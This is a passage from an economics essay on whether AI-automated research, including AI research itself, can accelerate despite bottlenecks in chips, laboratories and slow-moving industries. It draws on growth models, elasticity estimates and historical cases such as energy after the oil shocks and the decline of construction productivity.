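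Research grew while productivity growth did not, and Bloom and colleagues inferred from this that ideas were getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues measured ideas separately from productivity growth, by counting patents. According to the magazine Asterisk, the average firm's patents per dollar of research have risen by about 50 percent since 1977, although the data are noisy enough that there may have been no change. Breakthrough patents per dollar have tripled. A breakthrough patent differs in wording from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors built on it. Firms that patent more still grow faster, as they did in the 1980s, but after allowing for patents, the average firm grows more slowly than it used to.

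The study doesn't identify the cause. EIG suggests three possibilities: good practices spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest, an ageing population starts fewer companies, and large firms use regulation and political connections to keep out competitors. There is some evidence that competition has weakened. Asterisk describes research by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the typical firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones.

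If this explanation is correct, the usual estimate of r combines how hard ideas are to find with how well the economy uses them. AI scientists could then produce more ideas than the growth models predict and still add little to output. However, patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because firms can file more of them for legal or commercial reasons. Fort and colleagues also found that the stock market now values the average patent less, which could mean either that markets reward good inventions less or that the inventions are less useful.

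The argument also supports the case for ordinary automation less than it might seem to. A company that faces little competition may be slow to adopt a better production process and just as slow to let AI run its accounts department.

### Whether AI research is an exception

AI research could be unusual because better AI software provides more and better AI researchers. Erdil and Barnett accept that this loop might accelerate if researchers were all it needed. They doubt it would get far on a fixed supply of chips, because researchers also need to run experiments, which use chips. They say that if the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in AI research were 0.7, as one estimate puts it for American manufacturing, the loop would die out before software became ten times as efficient.

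Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the elasticity is probably at least 0.83. If researchers and computing power are equally important, an elasticity of about 0.7 means that unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress at most five- or sixfold. Davidson finds this limit implausibly low, since very capable researchers could design much better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the unpromising ones early. An elasticity of 0.83 would raise the limit to 32-fold, and 0.91 would raise it to about a thousandfold.

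He also points out that economists estimate these elasticities from situations where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them more capable. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and their median answer was six times.

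These are good reasons to distrust the figure from manufacturing, but Davidson's alternative is based mostly on his and other researchers' judgement of what seems plausible. The two sides are also closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson put the chance of a very large software explosion at 10 to 40 percent. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of one within three years. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who took the other side, put it above 50 percent.

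### Whether ordinary jobs come first

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it can fully take over research, because research involves much more than reasoning. They reviewed 14 tasks that a US government database lists for medical scientists, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. They judged that only 6 of the 14 require nothing but abstract reasoning, and only one of the five most important does.

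Critics have given several reasons why research, especially AI research, might be automated earlier. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so companies would replace them even if the first capable AI systems were expensive to run. A researcher can try many ideas and keep the best one, while a surgeon can't make many mistakes. AI companies also know their own work better than they know other industries' work, and face few rules about who may do it.

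Events in 2026 fit the critics' expectations better, at least in mathematics. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance, a 7-Year-Old's P(Doom) + The “Off Switch" Debate* (Shapira, 2026) discusses how the model found arrangements with more of these pairs than Erdős's grid of points. AI solved other major open problems later in the year.

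American unemployment was 4 percent in November, the lowest since January 2025, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Low unemployment doesn't prove that AI has automated little, because people can find other work or stop looking for it. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and 178,000 people left the workforce. But Erdil and Barnett predicted highly visible disruption, with AI displacing workers on a large scale before it transformed science, and economists quoted in Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) described layoffs as historically low. Building data centres had also created jobs, and construction firms added 95,000 workers between January and October after cutting 4,000 in 2025.

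Mathematics is an unusually favourable case for AI, though, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check many proofs. Erdil and Barnett listed proving theorems among the tasks that need only abstract reasoning, so the mathematical results are consistent with their analysis of tasks. But the results contradict the broader picture in which AI automates ordinary jobs first and makes scientific breakthroughs later.

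In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) offers an explanation for why AI has settled some famous conjectures before automating office jobs. He says that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive at real jobs. An office worker spends months learning how a particular company does things, whereas most of what a mathematician needs for a proof is already in the published literature. If that is the main obstacle, AI could also automate other computer-based research before much office work. The most important example is AI research, parts of which AI has already sped up.

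Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that the slowest steps in biomedical research are physical, institutional and human, and that AI mostly helps with the other steps. Getting a grant, for example, takes 12 to 18 months. Erdil and Barnett's prediction is much more plausible in biology and medicine, because a robot skilled enough to prepare tissue samples and look after laboratory animals could probably also do much of the work in kitchens, warehouses and factories.

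## Whether research can do without what slow industries supply

A mathematician needs little besides a computer, while a biologist needs instruments, tissue samples and someone to handle them. Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) covers both fields. In it, AI's effect on a field depends on what share of the research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much slow progress on the other tasks holds back the research as a whole.

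### Benjamin Jones's model of research

The model divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, where "machines" includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines in whatever way gives the fastest progress. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one. (Jones uses a parameter θ instead, where σ = 1/(1 − θ).)

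Suppose machines become m times as productive, and people keep only a fraction ρ of the tasks they do now. The rate of progress is then multiplied by

$$\left[m^{-(1-\sigma)}\,\frac{1-\rho(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}\,s+\rho(1-s)\right]^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}.$$

Here γ is the share of tasks that machines do at the start, and s is the share of the budget that pays for those tasks. The first term in the brackets is the contribution of machine tasks to the cost of research, and the second is the contribution of human tasks.

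In Jones's examples, machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the budget, and σ is 0.5. If machines become ten times as productive and take over 80 percent of the human tasks, the first term is 0.19 and the second 0.13. Their sum is 0.32, which raised to the power −2 is about 10, so progress becomes about ten times faster.

If machines became infinitely productive, the first term would vanish and only the remaining human tasks would limit progress. Research could then go 4 times faster if machines took over a quarter of the human tasks, and 225 times faster if they took over nine tenths. Research therefore gains far more when machines take over more tasks than when they become extremely good at a few. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". With these numbers, the geniuses could not make research ten times faster if more than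 half of researchers' tasks had to be done away from a computer.

The figure of 225 depends on microscopes, buildings and chemicals improving as much as AI does. In a case where people keep all their tasks, Jones calculates that infinitely productive machines would make progress 2.25 times as fast, but only 1.44 times as fast if AI did half of the machine tasks and the other machines stayed the same.

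The same correction is much larger when AI takes over most human tasks. Suppose AI does nine tenths of them at no cost, while the laboratory's outside purchases stay the same. The remaining human work and the purchases together make up 40 percent of today's spending. Progress can then speed up by a factor of at most 1/0.4², or about 6. In this example, the supply link accounts for nearly all of the difference between 225 and 6.

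More generally, if a share c of today's research spending goes on things that AI doesn't improve, the model's limit is

$$\left(\frac{1}{c}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}.$$

This assumes that the laboratory can spend the money it saves on more instruments at today's prices. Jones considers constant prices a reasonable starting point because research is only about 3 percent of the economy. That works for centrifuges, but AI companies buy so many of the world's advanced chips that they can't double their orders without affecting the price. If suppliers can't expand at all, the exponent falls to σ/(1 − σ), as it did for infinite software. With σ at 0.5, the limits are:

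| Share of spending on things AI doesn't improve | Limit if the laboratory can buy more at today's prices | Limit if the supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 times faster | 20 times |
| 33% | 9 times | 3 times |
| 67% | 2.25 times | 1.5 times |

So it helps a great deal if a slow industry can at least make more of the same equipment, as Binder's machine-building economy would.

The evidence for σ = 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found σ below one in each, typically about 0.5. But they looked at differences between researchers, not between machines. Growiec and colleagues estimate σ at 0.7 to 0.8 for equipment and researchers, which gives much higher limits. At 0.75, the 9 in the table becomes 81.

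### What different fields have to buy or wait for

Pure mathematics probably belongs near the top of the table. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that AI will speed up fields at different rates, depending on how far each can automate checking its results. Mathematicians can automate much of this with proof-checking software such as Lean.

AI research also happens on computers, but testing an idea usually requires training a model, which takes chips and electricity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing a model. If computing accounts for most of the rest, AI research belongs near the bottom of the table.

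Drug developers need laboratories and, later, patients for trials. AI can help find these patients, for instance by searching health records for people who qualify. But a trial that measures five-year survival still takes at least five years. Jones's model has no such delays, because it assumes a laboratory can do more of any task by spending more. Its predictions for medicine may therefore be too optimistic.

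Chip design resembles mathematics until the design is finished, because engineers can check much of it by simulation, but then a factory has to make the chip. Much of the past progress in chips came from fitting more transistors onto them, which depends on experiments with manufacturing equipment. An AI system that only draws layouts would therefore automate a small part of hardware research, and the high returns to that research are very important in Davidson and colleagues' model.

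Records of how scientists use AI show a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with the company's AI model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises the results in *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026):

| Activity | Share of researchers' working time | Share of Claude research sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
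| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |

Computer scientists make up 4.3 percent of the world's researchers but account for about a third of the research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academics, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.

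These figures show where scientists ask for help, but they don't measure how much faster scientists work. Still, the time shares can give a rough estimate of the possible speedup in Jones's model. If AI did all of researchers' work except collecting data, and a third of the budget still went on equipment and materials that didn't improve, research would become less than four times faster with σ at 0.5.

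Scientists already report that testing has trouble keeping up with ideas. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 percent said it had shrunk.

One would expect a growing backlog if ideas became easy to produce and experiments did not. AI could still be speeding up science, because a scientist with 50 untested ideas can pick a better one to test than a scientist with 5. The survey also relies on scientists' own impressions. Still, the bottleneck seems to be moving towards physical experiments and checking, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the checking of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science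 funders.

### Whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips

For AI research, much depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, companies use more of it per researcher, and they estimated σ from the strength of this response.

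In the simpler version of their model, Whitfill and Wu measure computing in raw operations. They estimate σ at 2.58, so if computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company uses about 380 times as much of it per researcher. This estimate implies that computing and researchers are good substitutes, so plentiful AI researchers could keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips.

The other version counts experiments as large as the training run of the company's best AI model, and its estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

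A made-up example shows how the same data can support opposite conclusions. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same and companies use 380 times as much computing per researcher, but their largest training runs grow a thousandfold. An experiment at full size now uses a thousand times the computing at a tenth of the price, so it costs 100 times as much. Yet companies run 0.38 times as many of these experiments per researcher, a drop of only 62 percent, so researchers must be a poor substitute for them.

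The right version depends on whether ideas that work in small models also work in large ones. If they do, researchers can test them on small models, and the raw amount of computing available is what matters. If they don't, a useful experiment needs more computing with every generation of models.

The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent, a ratio of nine to one instead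 of one to three. An error of this kind would be harmless if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

The higher estimate is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated, and it falls to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu use a different method. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 means that researchers and computing are complements, so a fixed stock of chips would eventually limit progress.

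Later research has mostly avoided the problem. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that progress in algorithms depends only on the computing used for experiments, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves that computing out of its model. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and offer no new estimate of σ.

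Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the whole feedback loop, using Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9 percent, though the figure has been rising. σ still matters, because if more researchers can't make up for limited computing, the productivity gain from each further point will shrink as AI researchers become plentiful while experiments stay scarce.

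AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected something in between. They said that computing power for experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but that AI could get much more out of each experiment. They thought progress might become 2 to 20 times faster.

### The limits of dividing up the work

More chips would not remove the two obstacles that Trammell described for Epoch AI: steps that must run in order and the difficulty of coordinating many agents. Only faster chips or better methods can make a single experiment finish sooner.

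Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. If each generation of AI had to train the next one from scratch, there could be at most four generations a year, even with a billion AI agents. Companies can partly avoid this limit by improving an existing model after its main training, or by finding methods that need less training. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

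Researchers can't try everything at once, so they still have to decide what to try and learn from the results before trying something else. Trammell calculates that if each of a model's ten trillion parameters had only two possible values, light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored every possible version of the model.

Only part of this problem depends on slow industries. AI agents could improve the software that coordinates their work, and companies could train them to approach problems in different ways, both without a new factory. But faster chips have to come from chip makers, so how long an experiment takes depends partly on the chips researchers can buy.

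### How fast the supply of computing power can grow

The supply of chips is doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

This growth is extraordinary by the standards of most industries, and it happened without robots on the building sites. It would still be slow compared with a software explosion. If better software multiplied the number of AI researchers by a thousand in a year while computing grew 3.3-fold, each researcher would have about 1/300 as much computing for experiments as before.

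A single company can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Taking the rest would have given OpenAI about seven to ten times as much, but it could do that only once, and its rivals want the same chips.

After that, growth depends on construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says a significant upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. The largest data centres take two to five years. Meta's Hyperion site, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, is due in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. Much of the computing power available in 2028 therefore depends on decisions companies had made by the end of 2026.

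Some of the limits are political, such as the local votes against data centres in November 2026.

### Ways to need less from outside

Researchers can sometimes replace an experiment with a simulation. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024) says that working out the structure of one protein with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein model, has predicted 200 million structures, which anyone can look up for free. Measuring them at that price would have cost $20 trillion. Nobody would have paid that much, so the figure greatly overstates the saving, but AlphaFold is the best example of AI removing the need for a slow and expensive experiment.

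AlphaFold could replace laboratory measurements of protein structures only after learning from decades of them. Most of drug development also remains, because someone still has to find a compound that affects the protein and test it in cells, animals and people. Benjamin Jones's talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026) adds the example of GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, which predicted about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. But a promising material is often only the start of a research project. Simulation can even increase the demand for laboratories by giving them more things worth testing.

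Choosing experiments better also reduces the need for equipment. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) at least as well as leading human experts. When more designs work, a laboratory has to make and test fewer of them. But this saving has a limit. If one design in ten works today, perfect choice would produce ten times as many successes from the same number of tests, and any further increase would require more tests.

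AI researchers could save much more compute if they learned to predict how large models will behave from experiments on small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many. They note that an advantage that stays the same doesn't change whether an explosion is possible. Researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as models grow.

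Automated laboratories increase the number of experiments instead. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, opened its Cloud Lab in March 2026. Scientists describe an experiment in plain language, and an AI agent gives them a price for running it on Ginkgo's robots. Parallel Bio is building a laboratory where robots handle liquids and collect data around the clock. If a robot were as fast as a person and never broke down, it could do about four times as much with the same equipment by working 168 hours a week instead of 40.

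AI's effect on laboratory work seems small so far. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes a spring 2026 survey of 300 life-science leaders, in which 54 percent saw AI providing value in regulatory paperwork, 13 percent in automating workflows and experiments, and 1 percent in the "wet lab", where people work with cells and chemicals. Respondents were apparently choosing the area that had benefited most, so AI may help in far more than 1 percent of wet labs. Even a fully automated laboratory would have to buy robots, chemicals and spare parts, and automation would not make its cells grow faster.

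AI can also help a laboratory get more results from its existing equipment. According to R&D World's *New survey shows just 1% report AI's value in the wet lab*, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Red Queen Bio found that GPT-5 made molecular cloning 79 times as efficient. Molecular cloning means inserting a piece of DNA into cells that then copy it. The gain applies only to that step. If cloning took 5 percent of a project's time, making it instant would save at most 5 percent. The laboratory would still need enzymes, cells and someone to do the work.

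More efficient software does something similar for AI research. At the pace that Davidson and colleagues cite, a year of software progress is like having three times as many chips. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a company will also use the better software in its largest training run. Its most advanced model then moves ahead as fast as its experiments do, so the number of full-size experiments it can run stays the same.

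### A measurement that could settle the question

The most direct test would extend the experiment that Ho and Whitfill propose by randomly varying how much labour, as well as computing power, AI research teams receive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents instead of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

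Asking managers is unlikely to reveal much about σ, because doubling the number of researchers would speed up research by a similar amount whatever σ is. The next table shows how much faster research would become if only the number of researchers grew, assuming researchers and computing start out equally important.

| Researchers multiply by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times faster | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
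| 10 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 100 | 2.0 times | 10 times | 35 times |

No manager could reliably tell 1.3 from 1.5. With a hundred times as many researchers, the answers differ enough that even a crude experiment could distinguish them. Hiring that many people for a test isn't feasible, but running a hundred times as many agents may be.

Such an experiment would have to use models of several sizes. Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate would be closer to the truth if extra agents helped as much with large models as with small ones on the same amount of computing, and their lower estimate would be closer if the agents needed more computing as the models grew. The experimenters would also have to make sure that the agents weren't just getting in one another's way. Trammell's proposed test with larger and larger groups of agents could measure this interference, for example by having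 them train the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently. It could also show whether better coordination tools let more agents contribute.

Benjamin Jones proposes similar measurements for other fields. Researchers would break a project into tasks, compare AI with people on each one, and vary the inputs to see which ones limit the result. PaperBench, a test of whether AI can replicate 20 machine-learning papers, already divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system in the original study scored 21 percent. In drug development, the same approach would mean varying laboratories' access to instruments and patients, and getting an answer would take as long as the experiments themselves.

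## What history shows about lagging industries and innovation

A laboratory that runs short of something can try to use less of it, but over a longer period researchers can also improve it. If batteries hold back electric cars, for example, some engineers will start working on better batteries. Economists disagree about how reliably this happens. Some have found that an industry innovates less when its suppliers improve at very different speeds, while others have found that a shortage leads researchers to work on whatever is scarce.

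### When some suppliers fall behind

*Bottlenecks* (Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson, 2024) argues that US productivity growth was disappointing, despite a surge in patents, because some technologies advanced much faster than others. The number of patents granted in the United States rose from 99,000 in 1990 to 208,000 in 2010, mostly because of computing and electronics. But better software and sensors are of little use to a carmaker if batteries, drivetrains and tyres don't improve too. The Toyota Prius, launched in 1997 and the first hybrid car to sell well, still ran mainly on petrol because of the limits of its battery. Lithium-ion batteries later made fully electric cars possible, along with products few people had expected, such as drones that inspect buildings.

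In their model, an industry's chance of innovating depends on how advanced each of its inputs is, and great progress in one input can't fully make up for slow progress in another. This bottleneck affects the invention of better products, unlike the shortages in most of the models so far. Firms can swap quantities of inputs with an elasticity of one, the same value that Davidson and colleagues use, so no input limits production the way a weak link would.

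To test the idea, the three economists compared each industry's TFP growth over five-year periods with that of its suppliers, giving more weight to suppliers on which the industry spent more. They had data on 462 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2007 and 42 other industries from 1987. Their measure of imbalance is the variance of the suppliers' growth, which is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each supplier's growth and the suppliers' average. Leaving out a term for each period, their baseline estimate for manufacturing is

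$$g=0.81\,\bar g_{S}-0.74\,V_{S},$$

where g is the industry's TFP growth, ḡ_S is the average growth of its suppliers and V_S is the variance. Suppose an industry buys half of its inputs from each of two suppliers:

| Suppliers' growth over five years | Average | Variance | Industry's growth falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% and 0% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.7 points |
| 30% and −10% | 10% | 0.04 | 3.0 points |

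These effects are large compared with the average manufacturing industry's productivity growth of 1.8 percent in five years. The middle row is fairly realistic. Doubling the variance from its usual level lowers an industry's growth by about 0.9 points, so the typical industry's suppliers were slightly more uneven than the two in that row.

The estimated effect of variance is negative in nearly every version of the test, but its size and precision differ:

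| Industries | Effect of variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing (baseline) | −0.74 | 0.12 |
| Manufacturing, larger industries count for more | −0.62 | 0.26 |
| Manufacturing without computers and electronics | −1.23 | 0.59 |
| All industries | −0.91 | 0.16 |
| All industries, larger ones count for more | −0.30 | 0.28 |
| 30 broad industries in nine countries | −0.82 | 0.21 |

The fifth row is the weakest, because an effect of zero would be compatible with the data. (It becomes stronger again if each industry can have its own long-term trend.)

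A recession or some other event could affect an industry and its suppliers together. To address this, Acemoglu and colleagues used productivity growth in France, Germany and Britain to predict how American suppliers would do, and got almost the same result. They also found that inventors patent less in a field when the fields it builds on grow at different rates. But this second result shrinks and loses statistical significance without the class of patents that includes computers, so it may mostly reflect one technology growing much faster than the others.

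The variance of productivity growth across American manufacturing industries has roughly tripled since the early 1970s, and computers and electronics account for much of the increase. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that if imbalance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977–1987 level, manufacturing productivity would have grown by 6.5 percent instead of 3.3 percent (apparently per five years) in 1997–2007, and most of the slowdown in their data would have disappeared. They call these estimates suggestive, not definitive.

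They also identify drug manufacturing, basic chemicals and electronic connectors as among the industries that caused the most trouble for others. Surgical and medical instrument manufacturing was among the industries that suffered most. If laboratory instruments depend on similar suppliers, the same imbalance may have slowed progress in some of the equipment researchers use.

Acemoglu and colleagues expect "a rapid takeoff in aggregate productivity" if the lagging industries speed up, a prediction they call strong and "perhaps even rash". However, much of this takeoff would have little to do with imbalance. If the slower supplier in the middle row of the first table also reached 20 percent growth, its customer would gain 8.1 points from the higher average and only 0.7 from the lower variance. Any theory in which better supplies help an industry would predict the 8.1-point gain.

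### Doubts about the productivity data

Fernald and Piga (2023), in *Comment on "Bottlenecks"*, object that the original paper's main dataset looks very different from other records of American productivity. Growth slowed after the early 1970s, picked up in the mid-1990s and slowed again in the mid-2000s, and they say the paper doesn't discuss any of these changes. Comparing 1997–2007 with earlier decades also combines most of the boom with the start of the slowdown that followed.

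They found an anomaly in how the data divide costs among inputs, but correcting it made the results stronger, if anything. More seriously, when they repeated the analysis with better data on broader industries, uneven progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth.

Broad categories could hide the effect. If batteries and light bulbs belong to the same industry, its average won't show that only one of them improved. But Acemoglu and colleagues still found a negative effect when they grouped their American data into 30 broad industries, so the categories probably don't explain the whole disagreement. The productivity figures must also differ in some way that matters. Fernald and Piga call the harm from unbalanced innovation "an intriguing conjecture", which seems right, and the claim that growth would have doubled deserves even less confidence.

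### Why a shortage can attract research

In their work on lagging suppliers, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether markets tend to clear bottlenecks or make them worse. The main reason to expect markets to clear them is directed technical change, in which inventors choose what to improve based on what pays best. Acemoglu set out the condition for this in a 2002 paper. Scarcity makes an input more expensive, so saving a unit of it is worth more, but there are also fewer units to use an invention on. The effect of the higher price is stronger if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below one.

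The constant-elasticity production function shows why. Let E be the supply of a scarce input such as energy and X the supply of everything else, and let A_E and A_X measure how much the economy gets out of each unit. The ratio of spending on the two is then

$$\frac{s_E}{s_X}=\frac{b}{a}\left(\frac{A_E E}{A_X X}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}.$$

An invention that makes energy go 1 percent further raises output by s_E percent, so the reward for saving an input depends on how much firms spend on it. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, so halving the energy supply doubles both spending on energy relative to everything else and the relative reward for saving energy. At σ = 2 the exponent is one half, so the same shortage would reduce the relative reward by about 29 percent, and inventors would work on other things.

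A low elasticity of substitution makes a bottleneck harmful, but it also makes the bottleneck profitable to remove. If research responds strongly enough to this incentive, spending shares eventually become stable, as they are when σ is one. Davidson and colleagues' assumption about substitution could therefore be reasonable over several decades even if it is badly wrong over a year or two.

Inventors may respond too weakly, though, because in the model of lagging suppliers, a firm that improves batteries earns money from the batteries but nothing from the new products that other industries invent as a result. Governments can partly compensate for this weak incentive. Chicago Booth Review's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns* (2023) notes that American clean-energy laws revived carmakers' interest in electric vehicles in the 1990s, and that a 2009 stimulus law provided billions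 of dollars for battery technology and charging stations.

### Energy after the oil shocks

The oil crises of the 1970s are a useful test of directed technical change because fuel suddenly became expensive for reasons that had little to do with American technology. *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) studies US use of oil, coal and gas from 1949 to 2009. When fuel prices rose, the share of output spent on fuel rose almost in step, which means firms could hardly replace fuel with anything else in the short run. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution close to zero and uses 0.02 in its main illustration.

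They used that value to calculate how efficiently the economy used energy each year. Energy-saving technology improved by only 0.1 percent a year until 1973 and by 2.54 percent a year afterwards. At the later rate, the economy used energy about two and a half times as efficiently in 2009 as in 1973.

When energy-saving technology improved faster, technology for using capital and labour tended to improve more slowly, so progress in the first seems to have held back the second. In the model, this happens because the total amount of research is assumed to be fixed. The size of the trade-off depends on energy's share of costs. If that share is 7 percent, giving up 0.1 percentage points of annual growth in the technology for capital and labour allows about 1.3 points more in the technology for energy.

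Hassler and colleagues estimate that energy's share of output will eventually settle at around 7 percent, with consumption growing at about 1.9 percent a year, slightly slower than in the past. Without research into saving energy, the share would rise towards 100 percent as fuel became scarcer. In the 2021 *Journal of Political Economy* version, they again find very little substitution in the short run and much more in the long run. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), a global model by the same three economists, has the same feature.

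The evidence is less clear-cut than the jump from 0.1 to 2.54 percent suggests. When the elasticity is almost zero, "energy-saving technology" is practically the same as output per unit of fuel, which also rises when a country produces more software and less steel, or imports goods that take a lot of energy to make. Hassler and colleagues looked at manufacturing separately and found a similar but less pronounced change in the 1970s. Their data also leave out nuclear and hydroelectric power, so replacing an oil-fired power station with a nuclear one would look like an improvement in efficiency. The slowdown in productivity growth in the 1970s has several possible causes, so energy research may not have been what held back other technology.

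Still, the economy kept growing despite relying on an input that firms could barely replace in the short run, and the timing suggests that directed research was probably part of the reason. This gives some support to the view that automated research will overcome shortages of chips or power.

### Fifty years of decline in construction

Construction became much more expensive too, but its productivity fell. In a 2022 draft paper, Goolsbee and Syverson calculate that American construction workers each produced about 40 percent less in 2020 than in 1970, after adjusting for prices. In the 1950s and well into the 1960s, construction productivity had grown faster than productivity in the economy as a whole. Manufacturing, which also assembles physical things, increased its output per worker more than ninefold between 1950 and 2020.

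From 1970 on, construction prices rose 5.5 percent a year while overall prices rose 3.4 percent. Over 50 years, this made construction about 2.7 times as expensive relative to everything else. One might have expected inventors to respond as they did when oil became expensive.

The theory of directed technical change offers a partial answer. In this theory, the reward for improving an industry depends on total spending on what it produces. Energy's share of GDP rose sharply after the first oil shock, but construction's stayed fairly steady at around 4.3 percent, because the country bought less construction than it would have at lower prices. The reward for improving construction therefore never jumped as it did for energy. That reward would jump in Binder's fastest-growing economy, where construction makes up nearly a fifth of output. But the actual reward didn't shrink either, so this can't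 explain why the industry went from above-average progress to decline.

Part of the decline may be a measurement problem. Construction productivity nearly keeps pace with the rest of the economy if output is adjusted with the general price index instead of the industry's own. The industry's index could overstate inflation by missing improvements such as better insulation. *Five Decades of Decline* (Yeh 2025), a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, cites an estimate by Daniel Garcia and Raven Molloy that missed quality improvements lower measured productivity growth by at most half a percentage point a year. Correcting for this would make productivity roughly flat instead of falling, but its growth would still trail that of the whole economy by nearly 2 percentage points a year.

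Physical measures of productivity avoid the price problem. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) finds that housebuilding productivity stagnated or fell by these measures too, and that builders now get less output from their materials.

The construction industry's stock of buildings and equipment grew 7.8-fold between 1950 and 2020, compared with 6.5-fold for the whole economy, so too little investment does not explain its lag. Regulation is a more promising explanation, which Leonardo D'Amico, Edward Glaeser and colleagues examined in a 2024 working paper. According to Yeh's summary, they argue that large housing projects have more trouble getting approval, so developers choose smaller ones. Building firms then stay small and have less reason to invest in better methods, because they can use them on fewer houses. The number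 of houses started per worker rose quickly after the Second World War and fell after 1970, at roughly the time when land-use rules became stricter.

D'Amico and colleagues estimate that construction productivity could be 60 percent higher if building firms were as large as manufacturers. By Goolsbee and Syverson's figures, productivity has fallen to 60 percent of its 1970 level, so this gain would only bring it back to about 96 percent of that level. Small firms could therefore account for the decline, but something else would have to explain why construction didn't improve over those 50 years as other industries did.

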